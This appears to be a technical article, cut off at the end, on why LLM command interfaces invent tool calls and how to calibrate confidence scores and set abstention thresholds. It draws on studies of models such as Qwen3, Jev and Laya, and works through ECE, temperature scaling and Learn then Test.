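A prompt for a tool-calling model usually contains role instructions, descriptions of the tools, and a template showing how to write a call. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) removed these parts from Qwen3-8B's prompt and measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with a tool call. They paired each of 200 coding tasks with two requests, one neutral and one that asked only for analysis, such as discussing the code.

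| Prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| No format template | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| No tool descriptions | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The template made the model tend to call a tool, and the tool descriptions made that tendency depend on the request. With the template alone, the model was almost certain to make a call even when the user wanted a discussion. Part of the descriptions' effect came from their length, since replacing them with other text of the same length gave a result between those for the template alone and the template with descriptions.

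Gong and colleagues used coding tasks and didn't test whether the calls were right, so their percentages are weak evidence about lights and locks. But their method is easy to copy. An integrator can shorten the format template, add an example that ends in "None", or expand the device descriptions, making one change per run. If the invented-action rate changes a lot, the prompt is at least part of the cause.

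A strict prompt isn't enough for every model. The Wactorz prompt prohibited substitution, but the two worst models substituted anyway. Yin and colleagues also found that instructions reduced made-up tool use only slightly. But the cautious prompt that Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash improved its judgment, so a prompt change is worth trying before rejecting a model.

### What training changes

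If the rate stays high with a clean output format, sensible function names and a careful prompt, the remaining possible cause is the model itself. Swapping in another model and changing nothing else tests this. A larger version of the same model may not help, because training seems to matter more than size here. In the results from Zhao and colleagues, the Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B output questions about missing details in 78.5% to 84.0% of conversations, while the rate for Hammer-2.1-7B was 83.5 points lower than for the similarly sized Qwen3-8B.

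In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tried to train the right behaviour directly. Their benchmark sorts responses into four types: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that the model can't answer. They started with questions that a tool could answer. To create cases for the last two types, they removed a required detail or wrote a related question that the tool couldn't answer. A direct answer was always wrong, because every question needed live data, a database or some other tool.

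They then trained two small models in three ways. The baseline learned from existing tool-calling examples. A second version also learned from correct responses to When2Call questions. A third used *preference training*, in which the model receives a right and a wrong response to the same question and learns to favour the right one.

| Model and training | Called a tool when it had none | Correct when no tool was relevant | Correct calls when a tool was relevant |
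|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 16% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, added examples | 4.3% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| 4B, preference training | 1.9% | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8B, baseline | 19% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, added examples | 7.0% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, preference training | 1.2% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

The first column can't show substitution, because the model had no real tool to substitute. The second column is closer to the air-conditioner case. It comes from the Berkeley leaderboard, so the improvement wasn't limited to the benchmark that Ross and colleagues built. Added examples made both models worse at calling relevant tools. Preference training avoided this loss in the 8B model and reduced it in the 4B one. The preference data included many pairs that ranked a correct call above a faulty one, to keep the models from becoming too reluctant to call tools.

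Training a model to reason may make it invent more actions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool in 34.8% of the cases where it had none. Yin and colleagues then trained it on tool-use tasks in two ways, with the same data and rewards. Training it to call tools directly raised the rate to 41.4%, and training it to write out its reasoning first raised it to 90.2%. Training on mathematics problems that involved no tools also raised the rate.

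Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the factor most closely associated with the increase. The experiment doesn't fully isolate reasoning, because the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, and that might explain the increase. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model is a cleaner comparison, and the effect there was mostly smaller. Turning it on raised Qwen3-8B's rate of invented actions from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tools and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% and from 46.6% to 50.7%.

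These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The finding still gives integrators a reason to repeat the unsupported requests after every model upgrade. The reasoning-trained model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so the model would have looked like an improvement on that measure.

### Fixes that mostly add abstentions

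Some attempts to reduce invented actions make a model abstain almost every time. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, a model trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time, probably because refusing earned a small but certain reward while the model was still getting few answers right. These were search agents, but a command model trained with a fixed reward for abstaining could learn to do the same.

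Ross and colleagues saw a milder version when they randomly paired tools with unrelated questions and trained their 4B model not to call those tools. The model's When2Call score improved, but it called relevant tools too rarely. Yin and colleagues argue that reducing made-up tool use "unavoidably degrades utility". The 8B model in When2Call is a counterexample, since preference training greatly reduced its unwanted calls and slightly raised its score on correct calls.

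Asking a model to reconsider can also lower its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues cancelled the first suspicious call in a conversation and told the model not to use a tool on that turn. GPT-5.4 then declined to act on a missing function in 89.0% of conversations, up from 65.5%, but the share of conversations it completed correctly fell by 11 points. Across six models and both kinds of missing information, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the five open models, at most 49% of the cancellations came on the turn where the model should have held back, and most of the rest blocked it when it should have acted.

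A variant that replaced suspicious calls with a fixed refusal, only on the correct turn, raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in none. It used the benchmark's answer key to find that turn. A deployed system has no answer key, so it needs another signal for when to refuse.

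## Checking whether confidence scores can be trusted

The usual substitute for an answer key is a *confidence score*, a number the system gives its chosen action to show how likely that action is to be right. The system acts if the score is high and abstains if it is low. This works only if the integrator knows what the number means and wrong actions get lower scores than right ones.

### Where a score comes from

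Command interfaces get their scores in five main ways:

- *Class probabilities.* An intent classifier gives every label a probability, and the highest one is the score.
- *The probability of the generated call.* A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole call. Long calls get lower scores just for being long: eight tokens at 98% each come to 85%, and twenty come to 67%.
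- *Agreement between samples.* The system answers the same request ten times, and if nine answers match, the score is 0.9. This can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.
- *A stated number.* The prompt asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90%".
- *A typed decision model's output.* The model returns a probability for each option on the caller's list.

Confidence scores that a language model states in its output deserve the most suspicion. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the model generates "90% confident" as text, and its probability of writing those words is not the probability that its answer is right.

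A better way to get a probability from an ordinary language model is to read it from the model's next-token probabilities. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave each option a short code, told the model to reply with a code only, and read the probability of each code as the next token. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the valid codes' probabilities had a median total of 99.7% before rescaling, so the rescaling discarded very little.

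### One name, several formulas

Even when two systems have the same probabilities, they may compute "confidence" differently. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found three formulas in just two typed decision models, Jev and the open model Laya. If *k* is the number of options and *p* is the highest probability, they are:

- top probability: *p*
- rescaled top probability: (*kp* − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1), which is zero when all the options tie
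- entropy-based confidence: 1 − *H* ÷ log *k*, where *H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ* measures how widely the probability is spread over the options

For a question with two options, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a top probability of 0.90 under the first formula, 0.95 under the second and 0.99 under the third. Laya returns the first score as `answer_confidence` and the third as `confidence`.

With three or more options, the formulas can differ on which of two answers is more certain. Suppose one request gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another gives 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The second has the higher top probability, but its entropy-based confidence is 0.16, compared with 0.39 for the first.

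Documentation may not make clear which formula a system uses. Brom gives the rescaled formula for Jev, as do Deußer and colleagues. But an unofficial Japanese guide, *Jev 図解ガイド*, reproduces a reply from the vendor's quickstart page with probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 and a confidence of 0.596. For those probabilities, the rescaled formula gives 0.76, while the entropy formula gives 0.59, which matches the reported confidence to within rounding. An integrator can avoid the problem by computing a score from the returned probabilities instead of using the supplied one.

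Systems that make several choices per command also need a rule for combining the probabilities of those choices. If the probabilities for the room, device and operation are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, their product is 0.49, their geometric mean is 0.79 and the lowest is 0.60. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as reasonable ways to score a chain of decisions. A threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the others.

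### Calibration

A system is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so one wrong answer with a score of 0.95 doesn't show that a system is miscalibrated. A calibrated system gets about one in 20 such answers wrong.

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers and ten bins, where the expected number of right answers is the number of answers times the average score.

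| Score | Answers | Average score | Right answers expected | Right answers observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2–0.3 | 20 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 30 | 0.35 | 10.5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 50 | 0.45 | 22.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 27.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 65.0 | 50 | 15.0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 75.0 | 65 | 10.0 |
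| 0.8–0.9 | 150 | 0.85 | 127.5 | 120 | 7.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 485.0 | 465 | 20.0 |

The differences add up to 62, so the ECE is 62 ÷ 1,000, or 0.062. The system is mostly *overconfident*, meaning its scores are higher than its accuracy.

Small samples inflate the ECE, because even a perfectly calibrated system will have some gaps by chance. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the ECE expected by chance alone. They keep the system's scores, mark each answer right at random with a probability equal to its score, and compute the ECE. They repeat this 200 times and average the results. For the scores in the example, the chance level is about 0.023 with 1,000 answers and 0.051 with 200, so an ECE of 0.062 from 200 answers would be weak evidence of miscalibration.

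The *Brier score* needs no bins. For each answer, the tester subtracts the confidence score from 1 if the answer is right or from 0 if it is wrong, squares the result, and averages over all the answers. A lower Brier score is better. (Brom uses a fuller version that adds up the squared differences for every option.) A system minimises its expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.30.

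### Ranking

A system that acts on high scores and abstains on low ones also needs its right answers to score above its wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and one no better than chance has 0.5.

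The next table compares the example system with two I made up to separate the two properties. All three give the same 765 right answers and 235 wrong ones. The *constant* system scores every answer 0.765. The *timid* system scores every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.79 |
| Constant | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.50 |
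| Timid | 0.247 | 0.237 | 1.00 |

The constant system is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The timid system has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, yet a threshold of 0.515 separates its answers perfectly. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that calibration lets the user of a model estimate its average loss but doesn't make the model useful for individual decisions. The constant system's owner can expect 235 errors in 1,000 actions but can't tell which actions will be wrong.

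This also happens in practice. Brom cites a study of Indonesian regional languages in which Jev's calibration error didn't grow but its scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A tester should report both properties.

### Is Jev calibrated?

Jev is a useful test case because its vendor advertises the quality of its probabilities. According to Almeida, TypeSafe AI trained it with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, though the company has not published the details.

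The largest study is favourable. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, 22 of which required it to choose from a list. Over the 279,925 answers in those 22, its ECE was 0.028, but three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers. The median ECE per dataset was also 0.028, while the mean was 0.061 because a few datasets were much worse. The ECE was 0.025 on CLINC150, 0.087 on Banking77 (bank customers' messages sorted into 77 intents) and 0.279 on a dataset of emotions with unreliable labels. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its calibration was generally worst where its accuracy was lowest.

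*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that, on a sample from Banking77, Jev's answers with a score of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those with a score between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

Good calibration isn't unique to typed decision models. Averaged over 33 datasets, Jev's ECE was 0.074 and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.075.

Sharma and colleagues reported less favorable results. They generated new test items and computed the right answers from written rules, so none of the items could have been in a model's training data. When the task was to rate the priority of a support ticket from 0 to 4, Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on how they worded the same rule. Jev was also underconfident on every question in their main calibration test. On the four questions they report in most detail, its ECE was 1.8 to 4.3 times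 the chance level.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, for several reasons:

- The figure of 0.028 covers only choices from a list. Two of Sharma and colleagues' four questions asked for a rating and one was a yes/no question. Deußer and colleagues also found Jev slightly underconfident on single yes/no questions, where its average probability of "yes" was 0.465 and the right answer was "yes" 51.8% of the time.
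- The fourth question was a choice, but Jev's median accuracy on it was 100%, and a system that is always right can only be underconfident. On a harder choice, about the intent behind a message, Jev was overconfident again.
- A large multiple of the chance level can still be a small error. With 500 items, the chance level was as low as 0.002 for some questions, and four times that is only 0.008.
- Deußer and colleagues used one wording per dataset, so their study couldn't detect sensitivity to wording.

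Jev's scores are fairly reliable on average for choices among listed options, but that average is a poor guide to any particular question. Even mild underconfidence can matter if the threshold is extreme. In a phishing test, Sharma and colleagues assumed that missing an attack was as bad as 20 false alarms, so any email with more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack was worth flagging. Jev's most likely answer was right for 98.4% of the emails, but Jev gave nearly all the legitimate ones more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack. A filter using that threshold would have flagged 498 of the 500 emails.

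The type of question can also change the score. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) gave Jev problems with known exact probabilities, such as working out a chance from counts. Jev's answers to yes/no questions differed from the true probability by 0.08 on average. When Porcedda offered "True" and "False" as two options instead, the average difference was 0.24. Porcedda attributes this to a hidden "don't know" share, which Jev drops before rescaling the rest. For example, if Jev held 0.40 for true, 0.23 for false and 0.37 for unknown, it would report 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.23), or about 0.63, for "True".

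This fits the data fairly well, but it is only a guess about a closed model, and Porcedda chose the formula to fit these answers. Sharma and colleagues found almost no difference between the two formats when they asked whether a customer was angry, so the effect may be limited to uncertain questions. An integrator should still keep the format the same in testing and in use.

Brom's test is the closest to a command interface. For each request from MASSIVE, a multilingual dataset of commands to voice assistants, Jev chose between the right intent and four wrong ones. On 1,000 English requests, Jev had an accuracy of 96.2%, an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.89. These results are good, but the right intent was always among the options. All these studies mainly tested version 1.13. The vendor has since released version 1.14.0, which TypeSafe AI's *Jev* describes as improved, so an integrator using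 it should measure calibration again.

### Correcting scores with a temperature

If a system is consistently overconfident or underconfident, *temperature scaling* can often correct it. The tester raises every option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature *T* above 1 makes the system less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

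The tester finds *T* by picking the value that minimises the *log loss* on a set of labelled examples. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the system gave to the right option. This doesn't take many labels. Islam fitted a temperature on 50 banking messages and cut Jev's calibration error on that task by a third.

However, the labels have to come from the task the model will be used for. Antunes and colleagues trained a small typed decision model and fitted its temperature on synthetic documents. On other synthetic documents, the ECE for choices fell from 0.188 to 0.033. But when they applied the same temperature to MASSIVE commands with four possible intents, the log loss rose from 0.123 to 0.232, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right intent fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The model was right on only 68% of the synthetic choices but 96% of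 the commands, so the correction probably removed justified confidence on the commands.

Temperature scaling has other limits:

- One temperature can't fix errors that differ between kinds of request. After scaling, a version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on all Portuguese commands, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate the second figure, though probably not by that much.
- If the system gets every labelled example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would make it completely certain of everything. The sample needs to include some errors.
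- Rounding can destroy the information that the method needs. Brom found that Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals and gives exactly 1.00 to one option in about three quarters of its answers. No temperature can change those answers.

### What the score does when no option fits

The probabilities over a list of options must add up to 1 even if none of the options is right, so a thermostat can score 0.9 when someone asks for an air conditioner that isn't on the list. The score measures how the listed options compare with each other, so a system can be well calibrated on supported requests and still give high scores to substitutes when the requested option is missing.

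Sharma and colleagues measured this by removing the correct department from the list for 54 support tickets. The table compares Jev with Laya and Kev-9B, another open typed decision model.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" when offered | Average score without that option | Average score on normal tickets | AUROC, normal against impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 56% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
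| Laya (English) | 100% | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Kev-9B | 98% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Jev was by far the most accurate of the three at rating ticket priority, but its scores were the least useful for detecting when no option fitted. Its scores were also too high when Sharma and colleagues deleted a detail so that two priority levels fitted equally well. Jev gave its top choice 0.89 on average, whereas a calibrated model would have split the probability between the two. A command such as "turn off the light" in a room with two lamps could cause the same overconfidence.

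Adding "none of these" to the list is the simplest remedy, and sometimes it works well. On CLINC150, Deußer and colleagues offered Jev all 150 intents and an out-of-scope option. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the unsupported queries and, judging from the published precision, for only about 1% of the supported ones. But Jev chose "none" for only 7% of the impossible sums described earlier, so an integrator can't assume the option will work on a new task.

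Antunes and colleagues compared three ways for a model to indicate that nothing fits. The first is the probability of an explicit "none" option. The second is a separate *adequacy* score, which rates how well each option fits independently of the others, so all the scores can be low at once. The third applies when the options form a tree, and stops at a general category if none of its branches fits. They tested these with a threshold of 0.5 on 627 questions, 146 of which had "none" as the right answer.

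| Method | "None" cases caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit "none" option | 25% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| Adequacy score | 66% | 29% | 0.76 |
| Stopping at the general category | not reported | not reported | 0.68 |

The first two methods rank the cases about equally well, so most of the difference between them comes from where the 0.5 threshold falls. Neither would be good enough for a door lock at that threshold, because the explicit option misses three quarters of the impossible cases and the adequacy score blocks more than a quarter of the possible ones.

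Another approach is to ask a separate yes/no question about each device, such as "Is this a request to change the thermostat?", and abstain if every answer is no. Jev tends to produce too many yes answers when most should be no. In tests that checked each text against many labels, its average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Thresholds well above 0.5 corrected much of this, so the approach may also work for devices, but only if the thresholds are fitted to the task.

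The probability of "none" also depends on how common unsupported requests are. If half of the commands used for calibration are unsupported but only 10% of real ones are, the system will abstain too often in use. Antunes and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the odds of "none":

new odds = old odds × (real rate ÷ (1 − real rate)) ÷ (test rate ÷ (1 − test rate))

Here the correction divides the odds by 9, so a "none" probability of 0.60 falls to 0.14. The correction assumes that the unsupported requests in the test differ from real ones only in how common they are.

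### A high score for the wrong refund

A system can also choose the right function but get an argument wrong. Eisele (2026), in *LangChain4j Decision Models*, built a check that runs after a chat model proposes an action and before the software executes it. The check used Tev1, a small open model inspired by Jev, to estimate the probability that the proposed action matched the user's request.

In one test, the user asked for a refund of exactly 19 cents, and the proposed call was for 1,900 cents. Tev1 gave the match a score of 0.936. Eisele had set the threshold at 0.90, so the check approved a refund 100 times too large. The program's limit of €100 on automatic refunds wouldn't have stopped it either.

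This one error doesn't show that Tev1 is miscalibrated, since about 6% of answers with a score of 0.936 should be wrong. But the errors may be concentrated in requests where the function is right and a number is wrong, and a calibration test made up mostly of other kinds of mistakes would not reveal that. Ordinary code can compare two amounts exactly, so it should check the amount whenever it can extract it from the request. If the model has to do the check, the integrator should build test cases with a wrong amount, recipient or order number and measure calibration on them separately.

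## Setting a threshold and checking that it holds

Even with a reliable confidence score, the integrator has to choose a *threshold*, the score below which the system abstains, asks a question or hands the request to a person. Raising the threshold usually prevents some wrong actions but interrupts the user more often. The integrator can calculate a threshold from how bad a wrong action is compared with an interruption, or look for one that reaches a target accuracy on a sample of commands, but a threshold chosen either way can fail in use.

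### Coverage and selective risk

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines *coverage* as the probability that a system answers and *selective risk* as the expected loss on the answers it gives. For a command interface, coverage is the share of requests on which the system acts without asking the user a question or handing the request over, and selective risk is the share of those requests on which it acts wrongly. If each request calls for one action, selective risk is 100% minus the precision of executed actions.

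The table shows both for Jev on 1,000 Portuguese commands to voice assistants, worked out from counts that Brom published.

| Jev acts on | Commands | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 53 | 100% | 5.3% |
| The most confident 90% | 900 | 21 | 90% | 2.3% |
| Scores of 0.97 or more | 819 | 6 | 82% | 0.7% |
| Scores of 1.00 (rounded) | 728 | 4 | 73% | 0.5% |

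A *risk-coverage curve* plots these pairs, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. From right to left, the curve starts at a selective risk of 5.3%, falls steeply until coverage reaches about 82%, then flattens. Asking about the 100 least certain commands prevents 32 errors, or about one for every three questions. Moving from the third row to the fourth adds 91 questions and prevents two more errors. Few users would accept that many extra questions for commands that control a light, though some might for commands that control a lock.

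At low coverage, each point on the risk-coverage curve is based on few commands. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk estimates based on fewer than 50 accepted answers. Risk can also rise as coverage falls. If a system gives its highest scores to a group of wrong actions, such as setting the thermostat when the air conditioner is missing, a stricter threshold removes correct actions and keeps the wrong ones.

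### Working out a threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong action costs *W* and a question costs *Q*, both compared with doing the right thing immediately. If the chosen action has probability *p* of being right, then:

- acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average;
- asking costs *Q*;
- acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *Q*, which means *p* > 1 − *Q*/*W*.

This rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong action is as bad as 20 questions, the system should act only when its confidence is above 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. At 5 questions the threshold is 0.80, and at 100 it is 0.99. The exam-style penalty described earlier is the same rule with outcomes scored differently, so a penalty of 19 for a wrong answer also gives 0.95.

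The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, because it treats each score as the probability of being right. Brom measured the effect of poor calibration on the Portuguese commands, counting each review by a person as 1 penalty point and each wrong action as 10. Sending every command to a person would therefore average 1.00 point per command. The rule averaged 0.25 for Jev but 0.99 for the multilingual version of Laya, which was overconfident, so automation was barely better than reviewing everything. Temperature scaling lowered Laya's average to 0.79.

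When a wrong action was counted as 100 times as bad as a review, the same model's average loss per command was equivalent to 3.04 reviews before temperature scaling and 1.28 after. Reviewing every command would have given a loss of 1, so even with corrected scores it would have been better never to let the model act. A single temperature corrects scores on average, but a threshold of 0.99 depends on the accuracy of the few scores near the top.

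A miscalibrated score can even reverse an action. In an example from Porcedda, a wrong action has a loss of 100 and a deferral has a loss of 45, so the threshold for acting is 0.55. Jev gives "True" a probability of 0.632, and the system acts as if the statement were true. After correction, "True" has a probability of 0.40 and "False" has 0.60, so the system should act as if the statement were false.

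An integrator could instead pick the threshold with the lowest cost on a labelled sample, which doesn't require calibrated scores. But at extreme cost ratios, that choice depends on a few errors. For a fine-tuned version of Laya at a cost ratio of 100 to 1, a threshold chosen this way had a cost of 0.90 per command on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold.

Different actions may need different thresholds, since a wrong action does more harm on a lock than on a lamp. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, because a single threshold from Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. However, each threshold needs its own data. When Brom divided 1,000 commands among 59 intents, each intent had about 17, and the thresholds either missed their target often or let the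 system do almost nothing. Two or three groups, such as lights, heating and locks, are more realistic.

### Why the obvious threshold often fails

Many integrators will find it easier to set a target, such as "95% of the actions should be right", than to choose a numerical penalty for asking the user a question. The obvious method is to label a sample of commands, try a range of thresholds, and keep the lowest one at which at least 95% of the actions were right. This threshold gives the highest coverage of those that seem to meet the target.

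A threshold can meet the target by luck. Suppose a threshold lets through 200 commands in the sample and its true accuracy is 94%, just short of the 95% target. About a third of the time, at least 190 of the 200 will still be right, which is enough to pass. The search tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, so it favours those that passed by luck. It tends to stop where the measured accuracy has only just reached 95%. The true accuracy there is also close to 95%, and is about as likely to be below it as above.

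Better calibration won't solve this, because the search uses only the order of the scores and the number of right answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the risk of a threshold chosen from a sample separately from calibration.

Taking the scores at face value isn't safer. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested a rule that sets the threshold equal to the acceptable error rate, which assumes perfect calibration. According to Brom, the rule's error rate exceeded the acceptable rate in about half of the settings tested.

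### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that allows for luck. It works with any model and treats each threshold as a claim that needs statistical evidence. For a target of 95% right actions and a 5% chance of choosing a bad threshold, the steps are:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the sample.
2. Start with the highest. Count how many commands reach it and how many of those the system gets right.
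3. Calculate the probability that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would do at least this well by luck. This is the *p-value*.
4. If the p-value is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower one and repeat.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

A very high threshold may let through so few commands that it would fail the test even with no errors, so the tester can skip it.

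Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled commands.

| Threshold | Commands acted on | Wrong | Measured accuracy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 99.0% | 0.2% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 400 | 10 | 97.5% | 0.9% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 500 | 16 | 96.8% | 3.4% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 600 | 27 | 95.5% | 33% | Fails |
| 0.80 | 640 | 32 | 95.0% | 55% | Not tested |
| 0.75 | 700 | 42 | 94.0% | 90% | Not tested |

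The obvious method would set the threshold at 0.80, and the system would act on 64% of the commands. Learn then Test sets it at 0.90, which lowers that share to 50%. The measured accuracy at 0.85 is above 95%, but a system that only just met the target would do at least that well a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that a threshold of 0.85 meets the target.

Testing several thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, and one remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance among the tests. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure makes this unnecessary. The method can choose a threshold whose true accuracy is below 95% only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

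The guarantee is that, in at least 95% of possible samples, the chosen threshold has a true accuracy of at least 95%. It requires the sample and future requests to come independently from the same population. It does not ensure any minimum coverage. If the scores rank answers badly, there may be no threshold that passes, and the system would have to ask about every request.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents the same procedure in a form that uses confidence limits and may be easier to code. At each threshold, the tester calculates an upper limit on the error rate, and keeps lowering the threshold while that limit stays within the target.

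### How often each method kept its target

Brom compared the two methods in 190 evaluations, covering Jev and several versions of Laya in many languages and a few subject areas, with accuracy targets from 90% to 99%. Each evaluation treated a fixed set of labelled items as the whole population. It drew thousands of random samples from that set, chose a threshold on each sample, and checked each threshold's accuracy on the full set. A method failed an evaluation if its thresholds clearly missed the target in more than 5% of the samples.

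The obvious method failed 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed none. Some results on voice-assistant commands show how much coverage this cost:

| Model, language and target | Obvious method: coverage | Missed target | Learn then Test: coverage | Missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese, 95% | 99.3% | 41.6% | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| Jev, Portuguese, 99% | 84.8% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 1.4% |
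| Jev, English, 99% | 88.0% | 48.7% | 44.7% | 1.7% |
| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese, 99% | 95.3% | 40.8% | 85.1% | 1.9% |

At a target of 95%, the more careful method barely reduced Jev's coverage. At 99%, it cut coverage by roughly half or more. These coverage figures are averages that include samples where no threshold passed and the system did nothing, which counts as meeting the target. Jev's rounding contributes to the loss of coverage, because no threshold can separate the many answers that share a score of 1.00.

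The zero failures in 190 also depend on the design, in which the samples and the check used the same items. Brom repeated six of the cases with about 3,000 new commands per language from the same dataset, and Learn then Test missed its target in two of the six. In the worse of those two, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy was only one point lower on the new commands, but its thresholds missed the 99% target in 30% of the samples. Near-duplicates of the original test commands in Laya's training data may have made the model look better than it was.

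Learn then Test is clearly the better of the two methods, but its guarantee does not replace a final test on commands that were not used to choose the threshold.

### How many commands a threshold needs

A closely related method, the *Beta lower-bound rule*, starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely. After *c* correct actions out of *n*, the true accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters *c* + 1 and *n* − *c* + 1. A threshold qualifies if the accuracy has at least a 95% probability of being above the target. The version Brom tested then picks the lowest threshold that qualifies, even if a higher one fails.

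If the system makes no errors in *n* accepted commands, the probability that its accuracy is below a target *a* is *a*ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to at most 5% gives the smallest sample that could ever qualify:

| Target accuracy | Accepted commands needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 58 |
| 99% | 298 |
| 99.5% | 597 |

Learn then Test needs one more command in each case. These counts include only accepted commands, meaning those on which the system acts. If the system accepts half of all commands, a 99% target needs about 600 labelled commands, with no errors among those it accepts. A single error raises the requirement from 298 accepted commands to 472.

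With a sample of 250 and a target of 99%, neither rule ever found a threshold. The obvious method still produced one, but that threshold missed the target in 50% to 65% of trials. Finding no threshold is more useful here, because the integrator then knows to collect more commands.

The Beta rule had higher average coverage than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 evaluations and lower coverage in none, but it has no guarantee. It clearly failed one evaluation, and six others were too close to call. The extra failures occurred when it picked a threshold below one that had failed, particularly when this raised coverage sharply. An integrator can run both methods on the same sample and use the Learn then Test result if they disagree.

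### When the requests change

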